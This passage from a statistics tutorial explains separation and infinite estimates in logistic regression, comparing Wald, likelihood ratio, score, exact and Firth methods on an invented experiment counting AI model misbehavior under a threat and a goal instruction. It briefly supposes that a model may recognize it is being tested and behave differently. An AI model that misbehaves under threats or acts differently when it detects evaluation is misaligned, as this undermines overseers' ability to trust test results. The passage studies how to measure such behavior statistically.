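Leaving out the interaction does not always make the estimates finite, either. If the cell with only the goal instruction had also produced no misbehavior, there would have been no misbehavior without the threat. The model without the interaction would then also give an infinite estimate for the threat's effect.

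### What software prints instead of infinity

Fitting programs improve the coefficients in steps and stop when the fit hardly changes. The standard algorithm sets the size of each step by dividing the slope of the log-likelihood by its curvature. For a zero cell, that is n × p divided by n × p × (1 − p), which is almost exactly 1 when p is small. Each step therefore lowers the log-odds by about 1 until the program stops.

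For the invented data, entered as 400 separate rollouts, the default settings of the statistics language R stop the search after 18 steps:

| Coefficient | Actual estimate | Printed estimate | Printed standard error | Wald p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −∞ | −19.57 | 1,075 | 0.985 |
| Threat | +∞ | 16.81 | 1,075 | 0.988 |
| Goal instruction | +∞ | 16.09 | 1,075 | 0.988 |
| Interaction | −∞ | −14.72 | 1,075 | 0.989 |

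The estimates and standard errors that the software prints depend on its stopping rule. If the researcher enters the same data as four rows of counts, the search runs longer and the intercept ends near −27, with a standard error of about 52,000.

R gives no warning in either case. It warns when fitted probabilities are numerically 0 or 1, but a probability of 1 in 300 million is still too large to trigger that warning.

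Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, also found an infinite estimate in basketball results. They estimated the strength of each NBA team from the first 262 games of the 2014–15 season, with the San Antonio Spurs as the baseline. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so their estimated strength is minus infinity. R reported it as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning.

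Other packages behave differently. In a worked example, UCLA ran one data set with quasi-complete separation through older versions of four programs. The data set had ten observations and two predictors, and the first predictor's coefficient was infinite.

| Program | Printed coefficient | Standard error | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 6.97 | 21.5 | Warns of quasi-complete separation |
| SPSS | 17.9 | 5,140 | Reports that it found no final solution |
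| R | 19.2 | 5,837 | Warns of fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 |
| Stata | none | none | Drops the predictor and seven observations |

All four programs gave the second predictor a coefficient of −0.12 with a standard error of 0.61. Separation does not affect finite coefficients like this one, so a researcher can still interpret them.

Enormous coefficients and standard errors are a useful clue to a zero cell, but they do not always appear. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) analyzes a survey about trips to a Texas lake, in which everyone who had paid the annual user fee had also visited. Logistic regression gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98 with a standard error of 603. A related model of the logarithm of the rate gave 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08, which looks like an ordinary, highly significant result. That model also predicted an 80% chance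 of a visit for one of the people who had paid. The only signs of trouble were warnings during the fit, which R does not store with the results.

### Why the Wald test never rejects

The Wald test divides an estimate by its standard error and rejects the hypothesis of no effect if the ratio is beyond about ±1.96. The standard error comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the estimate: the flatter the peak, the larger the standard error.

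Under separation the likelihood has no peak, and the program stops where the likelihood is nearly flat. For an empty cell of n rollouts, the standard error of the estimated log-odds η is about e^(−η/2)/√n. Moving η from −10 to −20 doubles the size of the estimate but multiplies the standard error by about 150. The further the search goes, the closer the ratio of the estimate to its standard error gets to zero, and the closer the p-value gets to 1.

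Rainey (2023), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, illustrates this with an absurd example in which a treatment produces 500 successes in 500 cases and the control produces 500 failures in 500. The exact p-value is about 2 × 10^-301, but the Wald p-value from R is 0.998. In the basketball data, the Wald test also gives no evidence of a difference between a team with no wins in 17 games and one with 13.

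The Wald test cannot reject when the data are separated, so its power (the chance of detecting a real effect) is at most the chance that the data are not separated. If the true misbehavior rate with neither factor is 0.5%, a cell of 100 rollouts has no misbehavior 61% of the time, so a Wald test of the interaction has at most 39% power, however large the interaction is. A safer baseline lowers this maximum, to about 10% at a true rate of 0.1%. Rainey found the same pattern across 150 simulated scenarios, where the Wald test typically lost power once the magnitude of the true coefficient exceeded two or three.

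A p-value of 0.989 for the interaction is therefore not evidence that the interaction is small. Likelihood ratio tests can still reject the hypothesis of no effect, because they compare how well the model fits the data with and without the effect and do not use the curvature of the log-likelihood.

### How to detect separation

A fit can converge even when its estimates are infinite. In simulations of small clinical trials, *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) reports that separation in fits that had formally converged was much more common than other convergence problems. R's warning can also appear when the estimates are finite. Rusch and colleagues got the warning for both models they fitted to an older data set of 120 observations, but only the model with an interaction had infinite coefficients. In the model without one, the data overlapped.

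A fitted probability of practically zero is another clue, which Chang advises reading as a sign of separation or numerical trouble.

When a logistic regression for a factorial experiment includes every possible interaction, it has infinite estimates if any cell has a rate of 0% or 100%, so looking at the counts is enough to identify the problem. With fewer interactions, looking at the counts can mislead. Suppose the regression includes three on/off factors and all their two-way interactions, but no three-way interaction. There is no misbehavior in the cell with none of the factors or in the cell with all three, where the AI may recognize that it is being tested. Some coefficients are then infinite, even though every combination of settings for any two factors has some misbehavior. If the second cell without misbehavior has exactly two of the factors instead, all the estimates are finite.

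A linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum under linear constraints, answers the question for any model. Rusch and colleagues describe a version that searches directly for separating weights:

1. For each rollout, list the values of its model terms, and reverse all the signs if there was no misbehavior.
2. Look for weights between −1 and +1 that give every rollout a total of zero or more.
3. Among those weights, choose the ones with the largest sum of totals.

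If the largest possible sum is zero, the data overlap. Otherwise they are separated, and the coefficients with nonzero weights are infinite. For the invented data, the sum is 100 and the weights are −1, +1, +1 and −1. Repeated rollouts with the same settings and outcome don't affect whether the data are separated, so two rows per cell are enough, one for events and one for non-events.

The R packages detectseparation and divoRce run such checks before or after fitting. Ordinary computer arithmetic can turn an exact zero into a tiny nonzero number, so the checks need a tolerance for what counts as zero. When Rusch and colleagues set it far too low for the lake survey, the check wrongly marked two finite coefficients as infinite. Their package can avoid this error by calculating with exact fractions.

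### Large data sets are not immune

*Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis, 2024) used probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression, to model which of the 5,683,047 commercial flights within the United States in 2000 were diverted. Between steps 15 and 20 of the fitting algorithm, the intercept went from −5.52 to −6.38, and its standard error rose from 4.89 to 53.18.

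Over those five steps, the coefficients of all ten non-baseline airlines rose by nearly the same amount, while the other estimates stayed the same. A baseline airline with no diverted flights would produce this pattern, just as an empty baseline cell drives up the effects of both factors in the invented data. A linear program meant to confirm the separation had not finished after 12 hours on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) identifies such slowness as a common weakness of linear programming checks when a model has very many predictors.

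Having many observations does little to prevent separation, which depends on how they are spread over the coefficients. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) stresses that the estimate may not exist even with far more observations than predictors. In a factorial experiment, the number of observations per combination falls quickly as factors are added. Twelve on/off factors have 4,096 combinations, so 100,000 rollouts leave about 24 for each. If the true misbehavior rate is 3%, a cell of that size will contain no misbehavior almost half the time.

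### Why dropping the predictor or the cell is a mistake

Removing a predictor because it has a huge standard error and a p-value near 1 can discard a strong effect. Rusch and colleagues give an example from data on 6,544 eligible voters in Ohio. None of the 757 people whose household's party affiliation was unknown had voted in the 2004 general election. The probit coefficient for this group was −6.43, with a standard error of 31.49 and a p-value of 0.84, and R gave no warning. Removing the predictor would have discarded information that, within these data, perfectly predicted the outcome for almost 12% of the voters. With a method that keeps the estimate finite, the coefficient was −4.02 with a standard error of 0.45, one of the clearest effects in the model.

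Removing a predictor can also distort the other estimates. Köll, Kosmidis and colleagues (2021), in *Bias reduction as a remedy to the consequences of infinite estimates*, simulated count data in which a second predictor had a true coefficient of 1. Its estimate was 1.01 when the model included the separating predictor and 1.66 when the model omitted it. The two predictors were correlated, so the second estimate included part of the omitted predictor's effect.

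In a balanced experiment, where the factors are uncorrelated, this distortion is usually smaller. In the invented data, dropping the threat as a factor and pooling the cells gives an odds ratio of 4.2 for the goal instruction, compared with 4.5 in the model without an interaction. But the analysis then can't estimate the threat's effect, although misbehavior rose from 3 events in 200 rollouts without the threat to 26 in 200 with it.

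Köll and colleagues also tried removing the separating predictor together with the observations responsible for the separation, which Stata does automatically. The remaining estimates did not change, because those observations had no influence on them. For the invented data, this means analyzing only the three cells with events. We can still estimate the odds ratios of 8.1 and 3.9, each measured with the other factor present. But this discards the 100 rollouts from the cell without misbehavior, so we can no longer compare anything with the baseline or estimate the interaction.

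## Tests and exact methods that use no prior

An infinite estimate is no use for judging how large an effect is, but the data behind it can still show that the effect exists. In the invented experiment, with no goal instruction, the threat raised misbehavior from 0 to 6 events in 100 rollouts. If the threat made no difference, all six events would rarely occur in the same condition. This argument requires no assumption about how strongly threats usually affect models, so it should persuade even a reader who distrusts every prior.

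Rainey argues for testing without a penalty or prior. Either one gives a finite estimate, but the researcher must defend the choice, and a different choice can change the conclusion. The Wald test doesn't work under separation, but two other standard tests do.

### The likelihood ratio test

The likelihood ratio test of an effect takes four steps:

1. Fit the model with the effect and record the highest log-likelihood.
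2. Fit it again with the effect fixed at zero.
3. Subtract the second log-likelihood from the first and double the difference. Call the result D.
4. Compare D with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In large samples, D exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if the true effect is zero.

In the invented data, the log-likelihood is −86.21 with the interaction and −86.87 without it, so D is 1.31 and the p-value is 0.25.

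The first of those fits has no finite estimates, but this doesn't affect the test, which uses only the upper limit of the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood approaches that limit, −86.21, as the interaction goes to minus infinity, and is within a millionth of it when the software stops searching.

### The score test

The score test avoids the infinite estimate because it fits only the model without the effect. It then measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes as the effect moves away from zero, and a steep slope means that zero fits badly.

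For the interaction, the slope is the observed number of events in the cell with both factors minus the fitted number, or 20 − 20.55 = −0.55. If there were no interaction, the slope would have a standard deviation of about 0.63 across repeated experiments, allowing for the estimation of the other coefficients. The ratio of the slope to its standard deviation is −0.88, which gives a p-value of 0.38.

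| Effect | Counts compared | Wald p | Likelihood ratio p | Score p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, no goal instruction | 0 and 6 | 0.988 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Goal instruction, no threat | 0 and 3 | 0.988 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| Interaction | all four cells | 0.989 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Both tests give good evidence that the threat has an effect without a goal instruction, and neither gives evidence of an interaction. The tests give different results on whether the goal instruction has an effect, and the only evidence for that effect is three events.

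Rainey's real example looks at which of the 50 US state governors opposed expanding Medicaid, a public health insurance program. No Democratic governor did, so the estimated coefficient for Democrats is minus infinity. The Wald test gave a p-value of 0.995, but the likelihood ratio test gave 0.003 and the score test 0.009. In Rainey's *Computational Companion to “Hypothesis Tests Under Separation”*, a stricter stopping rule raised the printed standard error from 3,224 to about 15 million but left the likelihood ratio p-value unchanged. Two common default penalties gave p-values of 0.060 and 0.038, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

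Rainey recommends printing the estimate as ∞ or −∞ in the results table, omitting its standard error, and replacing the Wald p-value with the one from the likelihood ratio test. He also recommends a note that explains the change and gives the score test's p-value. Coefficients that separation does not affect can keep their Wald p-values, which in his simulations differed from the likelihood ratio p-values by less than 0.01 on average. He sees these tests as a supplement to penalized or Bayesian estimates, because a p-value doesn't measure how much a factor matters.

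### Intervals that are open on one side

The likelihood ratio test also gives an interval for the interaction. To find it, the researcher repeats the second step with the interaction fixed at values other than zero, refitting the remaining coefficients and recalculating D each time. The 95% interval contains every value for which D is at most 3.84.

In the invented data, D is 0.01 for an interaction of −5 and keeps shrinking as the interaction becomes more negative, so the interval has no lower end. D rises to 1.31 at zero, 2.88 at 1 and 5.57 at 2. It reaches the cutoff of 3.84 at 1.41, so the interval runs from −∞ to 1.41. The threat's odds ratio with the goal instruction could therefore be at most about four times its odds ratio without the instruction, and the data put no limit on how much smaller it could be.

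Without the goal instruction, the interval for the threat's odds ratio starts at 2.8 and has no upper limit, so a researcher could report that the threat raises the odds of misbehavior by a factor of at least 2.8.

A Wald interval is always symmetrical, so it can't have this shape. Breheny's lecture notes, *Inference*, compare Wald and likelihood ratio intervals using records of women in the Donner party, a group of American pioneers trapped by snow. The 95% interval for the effect of age on survival was −0.365 to −0.023 by Wald and −0.428 to −0.057 by likelihood ratio. In a data set of only six observations, the Wald interval ran from −10.4 to 35.3 and the likelihood ratio interval from 0.3 to 59.7. Breheny trusts likelihood ratios more, and notes that their tests are still valid under complete separation. However, the software must refit the model for each value it tries.

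But the chi-squared distribution is a large-sample approximation, so it can be inaccurate with only six observations or three events. Suppose the goal instruction has no effect and its two cells contain three events in total. All three fall in the same cell about 25% of the time, and the likelihood ratio test then gives p = 0.04. If both cells have a true rate of 1.5%, false positives occur in about 9% of experiments instead of 5%. This is within the range of roughly 2.5% to 10% in Rainey's simulations.

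Large studies can have the same problem. Agresti (1992), in *A Survey of Exact Inference for Contingency Tables*, describes a study of drinking during pregnancy with 32,574 observations but only 93 malformations, including five in one group and one in each of two others. The usual approximation gave p = 0.017 for a score-type test (Pearson's chi-squared) and p = 0.190 for the likelihood ratio test. Exact versions of the two tests gave 0.034 and 0.139.

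### Fisher's exact test

The British statistician R. A. Fisher offered a way to avoid the approximation in the 1930s. Take the threat's effect without the goal instruction, with 0 events in one cell of 100 and 6 in the other. If the threat makes no difference, any six of the 200 rollouts are equally likely to be the ones with misbehavior. The chance that all six come from the threat cell is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95)/(200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196 × 195) = 1.4%

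The opposite result, with all six in the other cell, is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.029. The calculation takes the total of six events as given, so it needs no large-sample approximation and no guess about the common rate of misbehavior. For the goal instruction, with 0 and 3 events, the same calculation gives a p-value of 0.25.

Fisher's best-known illustration involved a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She received eight cups, four of each kind, and had to pick the four with tea poured first. In the table that Agresti reproduces, she identified three of the four. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well 24% of the time.

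Taking the total as given is controversial. Fisher's taster knew that there were four cups of each kind, so both sets of totals were fixed in advance. A researcher who runs 100 rollouts in each cell fixes the number of rollouts but not the number of events. Mehta and Patel (1997), in *Exact Inference for Categorical Data*, give three reasons to condition on the total anyway:

- **Sufficiency:** the total contains all the information about the common rate, so conditioning on it removes that unknown rate from the calculation.
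- **Ancillarity:** the total says little or nothing about whether the two cells differ, so imagined repetitions of the experiment should hold it constant, as they would any other irrelevant circumstance.
- **Randomization:** if a treatment does nothing, each patient would have responded the same way in either group, so the total was settled before anyone assigned the treatments.

The first two reasons still apply to AI experiments, but the third is weaker. A patient exists before the trial begins, whereas a rollout sampled at random has no outcome until someone runs it. Mehta and Patel also show that conditioning preserves the promised error rate. If a test gives false positives at most 5% of the time for every possible total, it does so at most 5% of the time overall, however often each total occurs.

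### Exact logistic regression

Exact logistic regression extends Fisher's idea to models with several coefficients. SAS's manual page *Exact Conditional Logistic Regression* traces the theory to a 1970 book by the statistician David Cox. The method was hard to use until Hirji, Mehta and Patel published a fast algorithm in 1987. *Exact logistic regression* (Mehta and Patel, 1995) presented it as an alternative to maximum likelihood.

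In a logistic regression, each coefficient has a sufficient statistic, a total that contains everything the data can say about it. For the invented experiment these are:

- 29 events in all, for the intercept
- 26 events with the threat, for the threat's coefficient
- 23 events with the goal instruction, for the goal instruction's coefficient
- 20 events with both, for the interaction

To test the interaction, we hold the first three totals at their observed values and list every table with those totals. As in the fit without an interaction, the four counts are then k, 6 − k, 3 − k and 20 + k, where k is the number of events in the cell with neither factor. But here the counts must be non-negative whole numbers, so k can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

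The probability of each table is proportional to

C(100, k) × C(100, 6 − k) × C(100, 3 − k) × C(100, 20 + k) × e^(k·b3)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k of 100 rollouts and b3 is the interaction. The other three coefficients multiply all four tables by the same amount, so they cancel when we divide by the sum. With no interaction, the last term is 1:

| Neither | Threat only | Goal only | Both | Relative weight | Probability |
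|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 20 | 1 | 53.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 21 | 0.737 | 39.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 22 | 0.138 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0.006 | 0.3% |

The first row is the observed table, which is also the most likely one if there is no interaction. A negative interaction means fewer events in the first and last cells than expected from the other two. No possible table has fewer events in those cells than the observed table, yet the observed table's one-sided p-value is 0.53. The estimate of −∞ is therefore not significant evidence of a negative interaction, and with these totals no other result could have been either.

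Several methods turn these probabilities into a two-sided p-value. An exact version of the score test adds the probabilities of all tables at least as far from the expected count as the observed one, which gives p = 0.61. Zelen's test, which Mehta and Patel describe as an exact test of whether the odds ratio is the same in several tables, adds the probabilities of all tables no more probable than the observed one. Here that includes all four tables, so p = 1. The approximate p-values of 0.25 and 0.38 made the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

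The exact interval comes from the same four weights. As the interaction becomes more positive, an empty first cell becomes less likely:

| Interaction | Odds ratio multiplied by | Chance of an empty first cell, given the totals |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 91% |
| 0 | 1 | 53% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 24% |
| 1.41 | 4.1 | 15% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.1% |
| 2.48 | 11.9 | 2.5% |

The chance falls to 2.5% at 2.48, so the exact 95% interval runs from −∞ to 2.48. The likelihood ratio interval stopped at 1.41, which is too low for these data because the observed result would occur 15% of the time at that value.

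Programs differ in how they calculate the finite end. Stata's exact logistic regression command, documented in the manual entry *exlogistic*, allows a 2.5% chance of error there even when the other end is infinite, which gives a limit of 2.48. SAS allows the full 5%, which would give 2.11. A paper should state which convention it uses.

### Median unbiased estimates

The exact method can't produce a maximum likelihood estimate of the interaction, because the observed table is at the edge of the list and its probability keeps rising as b3 falls. Software instead reports a median unbiased estimate, which is the value of b3 at which a result at least this extreme would occur half the time.

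For the invented data, the median unbiased estimate is +0.11. With no interaction, the first cell is empty 53% of the time, and a slightly positive interaction is needed to lower that to 50%. The estimate mostly reflects how close the observed count was to the lowest possible count, so it is not a sign that the two factors reinforce each other.

SAS's *Firth's Penalized Likelihood Compared with Other Approaches* warns that a median unbiased estimate may be far from the truth. It simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 observations each, with a true log-odds effect of 16, an odds ratio of almost nine million. The exact estimates of the odds ratio averaged 152. But the lower confidence limit was never below 11, so all 1,000 experiments correctly showed a large effect. The upper limit was always infinite.

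An example in Stata's manual uses the exact method on data that the usual method can't fit. The analysis tested whether two blood measurements, each with three levels, were related to HIV infection in 47 infants, 14 of whom were infected. All four coefficients were infinite. Stata's ordinary command dropped one predictor after another and stopped with an error. Comparing the lowest level of one measurement with the highest, the exact method gave p = 0.007 and an odds ratio of at least 1.7. With the other totals fixed, the number of infections at the lowest level could range from 0 to 5, and 5 were observed.

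### When few tables are possible

A test with only a few possible tables has only a few possible p-values. In Fisher's tea experiment, the one-sided p-value can be 0.014, 0.243, 0.757, 0.986 or 1. A test at the 5% level rejects only if the taster gets every cup right, so a guesser passes only 1.4% of the time. Agresti (2001), in *Exact inference for categorical data*, notes that a researcher could use up the rest of the 5% by also rejecting in a random 16% of the cases where the taster gets three right. He adds that nobody would accept a conclusion that depended on a random draw.

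The test of the interaction is even more conservative. Only the table with three events in the first cell would be significant, and that table has a probability of 0.3% if there is no interaction. Fisher's test for comparing two cells is similarly conservative when rates are near zero. When both true rates are 1.5% and each cell has 100 rollouts, Fisher's test at the 5% level gives a false positive in about 0.2% of experiments, compared with about 3% for the score test and about 9% for the likelihood ratio test. Because the interaction test and Fisher's test so rarely give false positives here, they also miss many real effects.

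The number of possible tables can shrink to one. For the interaction between two factors with low rates, it is

1 + min(neither, both) + min(threat only, goal only)

where the names stand for the event counts in those cells. In the invented data this is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. If the goal-only cell had also been empty, the observed table would have been the only one with its totals. The exact p-value would be 1 and the interval would run from −∞ to ∞. A likelihood ratio test would not help, because the model without the interaction would fit those counts perfectly too.

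The problem is worse for higher-order interactions. A three-way interaction divides eight cells into two groups of four. If each group has at least one empty cell, only one table is possible, and tests of this kind provide no information about the interaction. With 100 rollouts per cell and a true rate of 1% everywhere, this happens in about 70% of experiments.

Continuous measurements cause the same collapse for a different reason. For example, a researcher might score how strongly each rollout suggests that the model suspects a test, record the scores to many decimal places, and add them to the regression. The exact method must then hold the sum of the scores for the 29 rollouts with misbehavior fixed. Almost certainly no other set of 29 rollouts has exactly that sum, so the observed data are the only possibility. Agresti describes this as common in logistic regressions with continuous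 predictors. Sorting the scores into a few levels makes other tables possible again but loses some detail.

### Mid-P values

The most popular remedy for this caution is the mid-P value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and all of the probability of more extreme ones. For the threat's effect, it cuts Fisher's p-value in half, from 0.029 to 0.014, which is close to the score test's 0.013. For the interaction, the upper end of the interval falls from 2.48 to 2.11. (It matches the SAS limit because half of 5% is 2.5%.)

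Agresti compared 95% intervals for the odds ratio between two groups of ten, using 10,000 random pairs of true rates:

| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Median expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.0% | 97.0% | 228 |
| Mid-P | 97.0% | 93.8% | 118 |
| Large-sample (Wald, on the log scale) | 97.7% | 94.1% | 61 |

Mid-P intervals were about half as long as exact ones, and their coverage only sometimes fell below 95%. The large-sample interval did surprisingly well, though part of its coverage comes from samples with an empty cell, where it includes every possible odds ratio and so always contains the true one. Agresti considers mid-P a sensible compromise when researchers can tolerate coverage slightly below 95%. He prefers the ordinary exact method when someone has to guarantee the error rate, as in drug approval or a lawsuit.

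The mid-P test does not guarantee a false positive rate at or below its nominal level. If the invented experiment had produced two events in the first cell, the one-sided mid-P value for a positive interaction would be 0.04. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then reject for two of the four possible tables, which together have a probability of 7.7% when there is no interaction. The mid-P test is also still too cautious when rates are near zero. With true rates of 1.5% in two cells of 100, using mid-P raises the false positive rate only from about 0.2% to 0.8%.

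### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Another approach does not condition on the number of events. In 1945, George Barnard proposed calculating the chance of a result at least as extreme for every possible rate shared by the two conditions, and using the largest of these chances as the p-value. This also keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, because the p-value is always at least as large as the one the true shared rate would give.

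Suppose two cells have three rollouts each, with no misbehavior in one and misbehavior in all three in the other. Fisher's test treats the total of three misbehaving rollouts as fixed. Those three could be any of the six rollouts, which makes 20 possibilities, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 5%. Barnard's test doesn't fix the total, so it counts many more possible results. If the misbehavior rate is p in both cells, the chance of this result is p³(1 − p)³. The one-sided p-value is the largest value this can take, which is 1/64, or 1.6%, at p = 0.5.

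Boschloo's test, from 1970, combines the two approaches. It uses Fisher's p-value only to rank the possible results by how extreme they are. Its own p-value is the largest chance, over all possible values of the common rate, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This is never larger than Fisher's p-value, because at every common rate the chance of getting a Fisher's p-value at or below a given value is at most that value. Boschloo's test therefore rejects whenever Fisher's does, and sometimes when Fisher's doesn't. For comparing two cells, there seems to be little practical reason to prefer Fisher's test unless one believes that conditioning is right in principle.

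Fisher objected that Barnard's method judges an experiment against hypothetical ones that look nothing like it. The objection has some merit when misbehavior is rare, because a worst case at a common rate of 50% is irrelevant to an experiment with six events in 200 rollouts. Agresti describes a refinement by Berger and Boos that largely resolves this. They search for the worst case only within a very wide confidence interval for the common rate, such as a 99.9% interval, and add the remaining 0.001 to the p-value. The test still keeps its false positive rate at or below the chosen level.

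These tests are much harder to apply to interactions. Comparing two cells involves one unknown rate, but testing the interaction in a four-cell experiment requires searching for the worst case over three unknown coefficients. Agresti calls extending these tests to problems with several such unknowns a computational challenge. Exact logistic regression can remove any number of them by conditioning.

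### Computing cost

Conditioning can require a lot of computation. There are more than a billion possible patterns of outcomes for only 30 observations, according to SAS, and about 10^120 for the 400 rollouts in the invented experiment. The algorithm of Hirji, Mehta and Patel avoids checking them all. It adds one observation at a time, keeps only the running totals, and discards any totals that can no longer reach the required values. For four cells, we can list the tables by hand instead.

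With a dozen factors and thousands of rollouts, the list of possible totals can still be too long to fit in a computer's memory. The R package *elrm* was written for such cases and draws a random sample of the possible tables instead of listing them all. Sampling makes the p-value approximate again, and the error can be large. When other tables have exactly the same probability as the observed one, random variation can make some of them look more likely, which wrongly excludes them from the sum that gives the p-value. In an example from SAS, the exact p-value is 0.6, but the sampled one is about 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the run.

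## Firth's penalized likelihood

For the invented data, the likelihood ratio and exact intervals give the interaction an upper limit, of 1.41 or 2.48, but no lower limit. To estimate its size, a researcher has to add information to the counts. Firth's method adds a small amount, with no settings to choose, and always gives finite estimates. It also reduces a bias that maximum likelihood estimates have even when no cell is empty.

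With most other penalties, researchers must choose how strong the penalty is. Ridge regression subtracts a multiple of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood, and researchers usually pick the multiple that best predicts left-out data. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2020) points out that this multiple can be zero when the data are separated, which brings back the infinite estimates. The paper's own tuning rule avoids this and can give smaller errors than Firth's method in small data sets with many correlated predictors. But the rule needs a finite first estimate, which the paper gets from Firth's method, and the factors in a balanced experiment are not correlated. Recoding the factors from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 can also change ridge results, but it does not change the fitted rates from Firth's method.

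### How the penalty keeps estimates finite

Firth's method chooses the coefficients that maximize

l(β) + ½ log|XᵀWX|

- β is the list of coefficients, and l(β) is the log-likelihood.
- X is a table with one row per rollout and one column per coefficient. A rollout with only the threat has the row 1, 1, 0, 0. Xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.
- W holds the variance of each rollout's outcome, π(1 − π), where π is the misbehavior rate that the coefficients imply.
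- XᵀWX is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the experiment would determine the coefficients. The vertical bars stand for the determinant, which summarizes it in one number.

In the model with an interaction, the determinant is simply the product of n × π(1 − π) over the four cells. Each cell therefore contributes ½ log(n × π(1 − π)) to the penalty. For the cell with no misbehavior, the contributions are:

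| Log-odds | Log-likelihood | Penalty term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4.86 | 0.75 | −4.10 |
| −4 | −1.81 | 0.28 | −1.53 |
| −5 | −0.67 | −0.20 | −0.88 |
| −5.30 | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.85 |
| −6 | −0.25 | −0.70 | −0.95 |
| −8 | −0.03 | −1.70 | −1.73 |
| −20 | 0.00 | −7.70 | −7.70 |

As the log-odds fall, the log-likelihood keeps rising but can't exceed zero. The penalty term falls by about half a unit for every unit the log-odds fall, and it has no lower limit. Their sum therefore peaks at a finite value of the log-odds, −5.30.

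Kosmidis and Firth proved that this happens in every logistic regression in which no term is redundant. If some coefficients grow without limit, the log-odds of some rollouts do too, and the variances of those rollouts shrink to zero. The log-odds of the other rollouts stay bounded while the coefficients grow, so those rollouts can't determine all the coefficients. The determinant therefore goes to zero, and its logarithm goes to minus infinity.

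### Half an event in every cell

At the peak, the coefficients satisfy one equation for each coefficient j:

Σ [y_i − π_i + h_i(½ − π_i)] × x_ij = 0

The sum runs over all rollouts. For rollout i, y_i is 1 if it shows misbehavior and 0 otherwise, π_i is its fitted rate, and x_ij is its entry in column j of X. The leverage h_i measures how strongly the rollout influences its own fitted rate, and the leverages add up to the number of coefficients. Without the term that contains h_i, these are the maximum likelihood equations.

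The extra term has the same effect as adding h_i/2 of an event and h_i/2 of a non-event alongside each real rollout. In the model with an interaction, every cell has its own rate, and each of its 100 rollouts has a leverage of 1/100. The additions come to half an event and half a non-event per cell, so the fitted rate is

π = (r + ½)/(n + 1)

For a cell with no events in 100 rollouts, the estimate is 0.5/101, or about 0.50%. This is also the posterior mean under Jeffreys' prior when that cell is analyzed on its own.

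| Cell | Events and non-events after the addition | Log-odds | Variance of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.5 and 100.5 | −5.303 | 2.03 |
| Threat only | 6.5 and 94.5 | −2.677 | 0.17 |
| Goal instruction only | 3.5 and 97.5 | −3.327 | 0.30 |
| Both | 20.5 and 80.5 | −1.368 | 0.06 |

The interaction is −1.368 + 2.677 + 3.327 − 5.303 = −0.67. The threat multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 13.8 without the goal instruction and by 7.1 with it.

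The four variances add up to 2.56, so the interaction has a standard error of 1.60 and a 95% Wald interval from −3.8 to 2.5. About four fifths of the variance comes from the empty cell, so doubling the rollouts in the other three would lower the standard error only to about 1.5.

More rollouts in the empty cell would barely reduce the variance of its estimated log-odds either, if they also showed no misbehavior. The variance is close to 2 because the cell contains only the added half event, and 1 divided by ½ is 2. With 1,000 rollouts and no events, the variance would still be about 2, although the estimated log-odds would fall from −5.3 to −7.6. When cells have very different numbers of rollouts, the added half events can reverse the sign of an interaction or cause a false rejection.

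A model without an interaction has only three coefficients, so the method adds 1.5 events in total and divides them among the cells according to leverage. The empty cell receives only about 0.15 of an event, because the other three cells largely determine its fitted rate. That rate is 0.69%, compared with 0.55% under maximum likelihood. The odds ratio falls from 10.3 to 9.0 for the threat and from 4.5 to 4.2 for the goal instruction.

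### From bias reduction to a remedy for separation

Statisticians added half an event to their counts long before Firth. *On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias* (Kosmidis, 2009) traces the practice to mid-1950s papers by Haldane and Anscombe. Haldane and Anscombe wanted to estimate a single log-odds with less bias, meaning a smaller gap between the true value and the average estimate over repeated experiments. Adding half an event also made the estimate finite for every possible count.

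Some researchers add one half to each cell only when a cell is empty. *Small sample estimation of log odds ratios from logistic regression* (1985) compared this with always adding the halves, using every possible outcome of small two-by-two tables. Always adding them usually gave less bias and smaller errors. This is a reason to choose Firth's method before seeing the counts, not only after an ordinary fit has failed.

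A fixed addition works less well in regressions. Later work on regressions with one predictor found that the best constant depends on the number of groups, and that no constant removes the bias for all coefficient values. The result also depends on how the researcher enters the data. Adding half an event and half a non-event to each of four rows of counts gives the table above. Adding them to each of 400 rows, one per rollout, would add 50 events to every cell and give the empty cell a rate of 25%. Additions based on leverage avoid this problem because the leverages of a cell's rollouts sum to the leverage of the cell.

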